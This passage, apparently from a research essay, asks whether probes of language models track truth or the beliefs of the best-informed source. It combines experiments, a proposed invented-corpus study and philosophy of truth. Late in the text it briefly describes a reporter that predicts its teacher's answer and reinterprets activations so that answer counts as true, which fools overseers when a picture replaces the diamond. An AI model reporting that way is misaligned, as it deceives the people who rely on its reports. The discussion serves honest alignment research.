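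These results are good evidence that the probes don't track the current speaker. They can't rule out that the probes track what the best-informed writer would say, because Alice is always right. Making Alice wrong as well wouldn't help, since the models had already been trained on text by many people who can add and who know where cities are. Fine-tuning adds a representation of a mistaken writer without removing those of the well-informed ones.

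De Bernardis's second experiment is consistent with this. He fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B, a modern model, on the same pre-Copernican astronomical texts. The share of continuations that explained the sky in premodern terms, such as celestial spheres and epicycles, rose from 35.2% to 65.4%, and the share that put the Earth at the centre rose from 8.2% to 15.9%. But when the model used premodern terms, it was no more likely than before to put the Earth at the centre (23.5%, compared with 24.3% before fine-tuning).

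After fine-tuning, the model's Sun-centred claims in premodern language fell from 12.7% to 2.2%. De Bernardis looked only at the model's output, so we don't know from his result what happened inside it. Historical roles barely changed the readings of Sturgeon and colleagues' truth probe, which suggests that this kind of fine-tuning changes whom a model imitates more than what it represents as true.

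### Facts that no document states

Researchers can test whether a model infers an answer that no writer gave by leaving the answer out of the training data and supplying only indirect evidence. *Connecting the Dots* did this with five cities, each identified only by a code such as "City 50337". GPT-3.5 was trained on about 5,000 examples per city, which gave noisy distances and compass directions to other cities at least 2,000 kilometres away. When asked directly, it named the right city 56% of the time on average. It also gave a probability of 57% to the right local food when the other options came from neighbouring countries.

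The model seems to have worked out the city during training. A model that hadn't trained on the examples essentially failed when given up to 200 of them in its prompt.

Nobody in the training data states what City 50337 is, so the model can't have answered "Paris" by recalling the majority view or the best writer's statement. But somebody computed those distances and knew that the city was Paris. A model that infers what that person believed would also answer "Paris", so the experiment doesn't rule out that the model represents a writer's unstated belief.

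Coins are better in this respect, because how a coin lands doesn't depend on what anyone believes. In the same work, the experimenters trained models on the results of single coin flips and tested whether they had learned the coin's bias. It takes at least 122 flips to distinguish, with 90% confidence, a coin that lands heads 80% of the time from one that lands heads 70% of the time. The models that had seen the 80% coin usually gave a higher probability to 80% than those that had seen the 70% coin, and the experimenters could tell which coin a model had seen in 22 of 24 cases for GPT-3.5 and in all 8 for GPT-4. The models were poor at stating the bias outright.

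*Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) reports that models fine-tuned to choose risky options could sometimes describe themselves as risky. Nobody had written this about the models, though whoever assembled the training examples knew it.

A small change would turn the coin experiment into a test of the two hypotheses. Suppose an expert whose statements about coins are right 95% of the time says that a certain coin lands heads 70% of the time, and the only other possibility is 80%. The training data also contain the coin's flips, and in fact it lands heads 80% of the time. The expert's statement gives odds of 19 to 1 for 70%, which is 2.94 nats. Each flip gives on average

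0.8 × log(0.8/0.7) + 0.2 × log(0.2/0.3) ≈ 0.026 nats

for 80%. The flips catch up with the expert after about 114 of them, and after 500 they favour 80% by about 20,000 to 1. As the number of flips grows, a truth variable should switch from 70% to 80%, while a best-source variable that represents the expert's stated view should stay at 70%. Researchers could train a separate model for each number of flips and see where, if anywhere, the probe's output changes. If it changed near 114, that would be hard to explain by anything except weighing the evidence, though a careful reader of the same flips would change her mind there too.

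### Thirteen invented writers

Researchers who write the entire corpus can choose how reliable each writer is and which errors the writers share. Some earlier experiments come close to this. Joshi and colleagues invented writers with different beliefs, and Ravfogel and colleagues trained a small model on a language with random errors, but in both experiments the most reliable writers were also right.

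Suppose a researcher invents 10,000 towers and decides by coin toss whether each is round or square. Thirteen writers each describe every tower, in separate documents. A specialist is right 80% of the time. Five witnesses, who make independent mistakes, are each right 70% of the time. The other seven writers copy an almanac that is right 60% of the time. For 5,000 of the towers, the corpus also contains an inspector's report with the true shape, so the model can learn how reliable each writer is. The researcher tests the model on the other 5,000 towers, which have no report.

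The log-odds weights are 1.39 for the specialist, 0.85 for each witness and 0.41 for the almanac, which counts only once however many writers copy it. With these weights, the pooled estimate disagrees with the specialist exactly when at least four of the five witnesses do, whichever answer the almanac gives. The majority view always matches the almanac, because its copyists outnumber everyone else.

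| Who disagrees | Towers, out of 5,000 | Truth variable | Best-source variable | Majority view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four or five witnesses against the specialist and the almanac | 285 | witnesses' answer | specialist's answer | specialist's answer |
| Four or five witnesses and the almanac against the specialist | 366 | witnesses' answer | specialist's answer | witnesses' answer |
| The almanac against the specialist, with at least two witnesses on her side | 1,834 | specialist's answer | specialist's answer | almanac's answer |
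| The specialist and the almanac agree, with at least two witnesses on their side | 2,515 | same answer | same answer | same answer |

Together, the first three rows distinguish all three hypotheses. The 651 towers in the first two rows separate truth from the best-informed writer. They make up about 13% of the total, compared with 3.5% in the five-writer example. The witnesses are right about these towers 81% of the time.

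The two variables should also respond differently to degrees of disagreement. The pooled probability of the witnesses' answer is 0.68 if four witnesses oppose the specialist and the almanac, and 0.92 if all five do. A truth variable should favor the witnesses' answer noticeably more strongly in the second case, while a best-source variable should be the same in both. This comparison is useful because it doesn't depend on where a probe puts its dividing line between true and false.

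Since the researcher chose the shapes, she could fit the probe on separating towers, using labels that don't depend on any writer. But if the activations store the thirteen writers' answers separately, a linear probe could learn the weights and do the pooling itself, much as a probe on Othello moves might learn the rules. So she should check whether the model uses the pooled answer, for example by shifting the activations along the probe's direction and seeing whether the model changes its prediction for a sentence that begins "The inspector found that the tower was". The prediction for "According to the specialist, the tower was" should change much less.

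The researcher could also test the argument from the loss by making a second corpus, with the inspector's 5,000 reports replaced by 5,000 notes that repeat the specialist's answers. If training rewards representing what later text contains, the first corpus should favour a truth variable and the second a best-source variable, even though the thirteen writers say the same things in both. Krasheninnikov and colleagues found that models can learn which sources to trust, which makes the first result plausible, at least for models with about a billion parameters or more.

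The model must therefore be large enough both to learn the lesson and to score properly. The flaw that lowered the scores of Krestnikov's smallest models had almost disappeared at 86 million parameters, where a model trained without any false rule assigned 99.7% of the probability to the correct solution. A sensible starting size would be around a billion parameters, with each version run several times from different random seeds.

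One more change to the experiment would distinguish a model that takes a vote among the writers from one that assesses the evidence. The researcher could make all of one guild's towers round, and identify the guild as their builder in documents that don't discuss shapes. All thirteen writers would call a few of these towers "square". A vote would then give "square" however the writers were weighted, and only a model that had connected the guild with round towers would favour "round".

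The inspector wrote nothing about the test towers, but by design he is never wrong. So even in this invented world, the researcher can't separate the truth about those towers from what the inspector would have reported.

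## Whether truth differs from the belief of an ideal source

Anyone who thinks a language model represents the beliefs of its best-informed writer can explain away an apparent counterexample by imagining a better-informed writer. Suppose a model trained on text up to 1985 gives a high probability to the statement that fish oil helps people with Raynaud's disease. No writer believed this at the time, but someone who had read the papers on fish oil and those on Raynaud's would have, so perhaps the model represents that reader's belief. If the model correctly gives a product that nobody had calculated, it may represent the belief of an imagined writer who multiplied the numbers.

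These imagined writers have different advantages over the real ones. More time would have let the bookkeeper work out his product, but it wouldn't have helped a cytologist in 1950, who needed a better way to spread chromosomes apart. So "the best writer with more time", "the best writer with more to read" and "the best writer with better instruments" are three hypotheses that predict different mistakes.

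Supporters of the truth variable can also explain away results that seem to count against them. If a model trained on text up to 1955 answers that humans have 48 chromosomes, they can say that it represents truth but had misleading evidence. A researcher who wants her result to count against either side should therefore write down beforehand which source she is testing and what that source has read.

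### A source who is never wrong

A truth variable and a best-source variable get closer as the source becomes more reliable. If the source is right 99.9% of the time, whichever answer he believes, the two variables never differ by more than 0.001. If he is never wrong, they are always equal, and no experiment can tell them apart.

Things that always occur in equal numbers can still be different. For example, a polygon always has as many corners as sides, but a corner isn't a side. Similarly, even if "true" and "believed by an ideal source" always apply to the same claims, they could be two properties or one property with two names.

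Truth trivially matches the ideal source's beliefs if we define that source as someone who believes whatever is true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fitch's Paradox of Knowability* (2002) makes this point about defining truth as what God would know, a definition that makes truth no easier to understand. To learn anything, we have to describe the source without using the word "true", for example as someone who has all the evidence and reasons well. Philosophers have argued about that kind of description since the nineteenth century.

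### Truth as the end of inquiry

In his 1878 article *How to Make Our Ideas Clear*, the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce identified truth with "the opinion which is fated to be ultimately agreed to by all who investigate". His example was the speed of light, which people had measured in many ways, some from the eclipses of Jupiter's moons and some by the laboratory methods of Fizeau and Foucault. Their results may differ at first, but they converge as the methods improve.

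This seems to make reality depend on what people think. Peirce answered that reality doesn't depend on what any finite number of people think. The whole human race might accept a falsehood until humans died out, but another species that later arose and investigated for long enough would reach the true opinion. On this view, the 40 studies that found 48 chromosomes were an early stage of an inquiry that was going to end at 46.

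Wright (2000), in *Truth as Sort of Epistemic*, points out that Peirce seems to have expected investigators to actually converge. The more cautious view that philosophers now call Peircean holds that a statement is true if investigators would agree on it at an ideal limit of inquiry, which they may never reach.

Hilary Putnam defended a related view in his 1981 book *Reason, Truth and History*. He called truth an idealisation of rational acceptability, in the way that a frictionless surface is an idealisation of a smooth one. Many readers took him to mean that a single set of perfect conditions would serve for answering every question, but he denied this in 1990. He wrote that the ideal situation for finding out whether there is a chair in his study is to be in the study with the lights on, with good eyesight and a clear head, and to look. Wright turns this into the formula that a statement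 is true if and only if people would believe it after judging it under conditions good enough for its topic.

Good enough conditions for measuring the lighthouse might be a dry day, an accurate tape and a surveyor who reads it twice. Putnam's version fits the best-source hypothesis well, because the best source also changes with the question.

### Truths that nobody can reach

Peirce considered whether lost books and buried secrets leave some questions unanswerable. He replied that we have no grounds for calling any clear question unanswerable, since a few years earlier nobody would have expected to learn what the stars are made of. But we learned that from starlight, which still reaches us, while a lighthouse keeper's breakfast in 1851 may have left no evidence.

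By the early 1990s Putnam had given up his idealised account. His example was Lizzie Borden, whom a jury acquitted of murdering her father and stepmother. We may never establish whether she killed them, but if she did, that alone makes it true that she did. Wright thinks Putnam conceded less than he seems to have. The evidence we can get depends partly on where and when we live, and truth could still be tied to what a suitably placed person could find out, such as the keeper, who knew what he had for breakfast.

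A short proof that Frederic Fitch published in 1963 is harder to answer. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, an anonymous referee had sent it to him in 1945, and in 2005 scholars identified the referee as the logician Alonzo Church. Suppose that the keeper's herring had an even number of scales, and that nobody ever knows this because nobody counted. Write p for "the number was even" and K for "someone, at some time, knows that". Then the statement "p and not Kp" is true. If every truth is knowable, someone could know it. But

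K(p and not Kp) → Kp and K(not Kp) → Kp and not Kp

The first step holds because anyone who knows two things together knows each of them, and the second because people can only know what is true. The two steps lead to a contradiction, so nobody could know the statement. Anyone who holds that every truth can be known must therefore accept that there are no unknown truths, and that for each scale, somebody knows about it at some time.

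Timothy Williamson replied that someone who believes every truth is knowable could switch to intuitionistic logic, which ties truth to proof. The argument shows that there are no unknown truths, but concluding that every truth is known requires cancelling a double negation, which intuitionistic logic doesn't allow. The result is hard to accept for ordinary facts. In this logic, if every truth is knowable, any statement that nobody ever knows is false. Since nobody counted the scales, it would be false that their number was even and also false that it was odd.

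Dorothy Edgington proposed that the person who knows the fact could live in a different possible situation. Someone in a world where the keeper's wife did count the scales might know that in our world the number was even and nobody knew it. Williamson objected that a thinker in another world has no obvious way to think about our world in particular, because by "the actual world" she means her own.

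Neil Tennant requires truths to be knowable except where knowing them would involve a contradiction. Michael Dummett requires this only of basic truths and builds up the others from them. Critics call Tennant's exception ad hoc, and Williamson has constructed a variant of the proof that he thinks works despite it, though Tennant disagrees.

Arguments similar to Fitch's proof work for rational belief as well as knowledge, so they apply to an ideal source too. If she believed both that the number of scales was even and that nobody ever rationally believes so, her own belief would make the second claim false.

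### When the ideal source changes the facts

Suppose the statement "nobody has ever measured the lighthouse correctly" is true. If an ideal surveyor had been there with a good tape, she would have measured it correctly and known it, so she would believe the statement is false. Her belief differs from the truth because we added her to the world.

Alvin Plantinga found a more general problem, which Wright restates in a simplified form. Suppose we define a statement as true if and only if inquirers would believe it under ideal conditions, and apply this definition to the statement "conditions are ideal". If conditions were ideal but the inquirers didn't believe it, the statement would be true, yet the definition would make it not true. So the definition implies that whenever conditions are ideal, the inquirers believe that they are. But then inquirers would believe the statement under ideal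 conditions, which by the definition makes it true now. The definition therefore implies that conditions are already ideal, which is absurd.

One reply keeps only half the definition, so that inquirers under ideal conditions would believe every truth but might also believe some falsehoods. Wright doubts that this fits the spirit of the view, because an ideal theory could then be false. Putnam's separate conditions for each topic seem to help more. The argument works only if the conditions for judging a statement are the same ones the statement describes, and good conditions for measuring a lighthouse aren't obviously good conditions for judging whether the surveyor had them. Wright asks whether the two sets of conditions are ever the same. They might be in the chair example, since someone with good eyesight in a well-lit study is also well placed to judge that she is in one.

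A fairly natural repair for a language model is to ask what an imagined reader of all the texts would believe about our world, in which nobody has read them all. This is close to Edgington's proposal, but Williamson's objection seems less serious because the imagined reader only has to reason from real texts, which are about our world. But the reader is then little more than a name for reasoning well from the texts, which is the role a truth variable plays.

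### The frog and the fly

If the two estimates are always equal, we might try another way to settle what a model's state is about. Philosophers who study how mental states get their content often discuss a frog that snaps at flies, and also at small dark pellets that an experimenter throws past it. If the state that triggers the snap means "fly", the frog is mistaken about the pellet. If it means "small dark moving thing", the frog is right. The dog and its retinal image raised a separate difficulty, often called the distance problem. Both difficulties arise for the chain from fact to writer's belief to text to activations, so we have to choose which link the state represents and then how to describe that link.

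If causes determine content, the content seems to be the nearest link in the causal chain. The activations depend on the height of the lighthouse only through text, so "this resembles a lot of text" is a better candidate for their content than either the height or anyone's belief about it. Roche and Sober found that no theory they tested gets both the dog and the mistaken fox right, which suggests that theories based only on causes and probabilities won't do better.

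According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content*, other theories hold that what a state represents depends on the functions of the systems that produce or use it, where a system's function is usually what natural selection favoured it for. Frogs that caught flies left more offspring. But if nearly every small dark moving thing in the pond was a fly, selection would have favoured a detector for flies or one for small dark moving things. PhilPapers' *Teleological accounts of mental content* gives this kind of indeterminacy about what a state represents as the main objection to such theories. *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things* considers neurons that might represent prey, a flying insect, a small target or a black dot, and warns that anyone who accepts that their content is indeterminate may have to say the same of many states that cognitive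 science relies on.

Training resembles selection, since it keeps the changes that lower the loss. Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024) conclude from this, in *Are Language Models Rational?*, that a model with only pretraining may have no beliefs, even if it contains a model of the world. Beliefs are supposed to be true, which is why it is a mistake to believe you are the head chef of a French restaurant when you aren't, but not to imagine it. The states of a pretrained model are only supposed to help it predict its data, and a false but simpler picture of the world would serve that purpose if it predicted the data better. Hofweber and colleagues add that fine-tuning for truthful answers could give the model beliefs.

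Both conclusions are open to doubt. A part's function can differ from the goal it serves. Biologists say that the function of the pineal gland is to secrete melatonin, not to leave offspring. Similarly, the function of one variable in a model could be to track the truth, even though the loss rewards only prediction. In fine-tuning, human raters reward answers they believe are true, so if reward determines function, the standard would be the raters' opinion. A function-based theory could favour a truth variable if the training texts recorded outcomes that the best-informed writer got wrong. If the truth and the writer's beliefs never differed in training, the theory has no such basis for choosing between them, as in the frog's case.

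The third approach is to look at how the system uses the state. By this standard, the experiments that shift a model's activations are also evidence about what the state represents. A variable would represent the height if it affects what the model predicts after "The tape showed" but not after "According to the handbook", and the author's belief if the pattern is reversed.

Interpreting a state by its use still requires a rule for choosing between readings. Herrmann and Levinstein connect their accuracy requirement to the philosopher Donald Davidson, who argued that we can interpret someone only by assuming that most of what they believe is true. Applied to a model of 1955 that answers 48 chromosomes, that rule favours the best-source reading rather than the truth reading, because "humans have 48 chromosomes" is false but "leading cytologists believe that humans have 48 chromosomes" was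 true. David Lewis's version would attribute to the model the mistakes we would have made with the same evidence and training, so it allows the model to be wrong about chromosomes. Herrmann and Levinstein prefer accuracy because it is easier to test, but they apply it to settled questions, on which both readings make the model right.

### Readings that come too cheaply

Another worry is that some reading will make almost any set of answers true. Putnam (1977), in *Realism and Reason*, imagined a theory that is complete, consistent and right in all its predictions of what we observe, and asked whether it could still be false. By a theorem of logic, a consistent theory of this kind correctly describes some mathematical structure with as many objects as the world has things. If we pair each object in the structure with a thing in the world, and let the theory's words refer according to this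 pairing, every sentence of the theory is true of the world.

Putnam argues that we can't explain why "cow" refers to cows by saying that cows cause us to say it, because "causes" is another word whose reference we would have to fix. He concludes that the idea of a false ideal theory makes no sense, and so agrees with Peirce.

Lewis replied to Putnam in 1984 that the world has a structure of its own, which makes some collections of things better candidates for a word's meaning than others. According to PhilPapers, Michael Devitt had argued in 1983 that Putnam's position was a form of idealism.

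A reporter trained to answer questions from a network's activations can exploit the same freedom. Suppose each statement produces 4,096 activations. Unless the activations of 1,000 statements happen to be linearly dependent, then for any labels we give those statements, even labels chosen by coin toss, some linear probe matches them. So there is always a reading of the activations on which the teacher's training answers are true. Testing on new statements eliminates most of these readings, but it doesn't eliminate a reporter that predicts the teacher's answer and then picks a reading on which that answer is true. When a thief puts a picture of the diamond in front of the camera, this reporter interprets "diamond" as whatever the network computes when it receives such a picture. It then answers "yes", which is correct under that interpretation.

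Researchers could require one short dictionary for all questions, in the spirit of Lewis's reply. They could also alter the part of the network that an answer is supposed to describe and check that the answer changes in the right way. Another proposal is to train the reporter on the judgements of people who study the insides of networks, so that its training answers are about the activations instead of the vault.

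We can also reinterpret a best-source variable as a truth variable by taking "The lighthouse is 31 metres tall" to mean "The best-informed writer believes that the lighthouse is 31 metres tall". But if the model also evaluates the second sentence and gives the two sentences different values, as it could in the test with the cytologists, this reading doesn't explain the difference.

### If the writers had been wrong

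If the best writer on some subject happens to be right about everything, a truth variable and a best-source variable could have the same value for every question in it. Peirce's test suggests that they would still differ. For him, what a belief is depends on how it would lead us to act in any circumstances that might occur, "no matter how improbable they may be". So we should ask what value each variable would have had if the writer had made a mistake.

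The specialist from the five-writer example is right 90% of the time. If three independent writers are each right 75% of the time, and all four give the correct answer to a question in the training texts, the pooled odds in favour of that answer are 9 × 27 = 243 to 1. A truth variable is then about 0.996, and a best-source variable might be 0.99. If the model is trained again on texts that differ only in that the specialist gives the wrong answer, the odds fall to 27 to 9 and the truth variable to 0.75, while the best-source variable falls to about 0.01.

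If toxicologists were about to overlook the danger of a new drug, despite scattered case reports pointing to it, only a probe of the truth variable could give a warning. Until then, a probe of the variable for the best-informed writer's belief would have had the same track record.

A sufficiently ideal source would have got the answer right in both sets of texts. Someone who says that the model represents her belief therefore no longer predicts that it will repeat its writers' mistakes. A sailor who needs the height of the lighthouse can use the probe whether the model represents the truth or the source's belief. A partly idealised source would still make some mistakes. If she had unlimited time but only the guidebooks to read, she would wrongly put the lighthouse at 31 metres.
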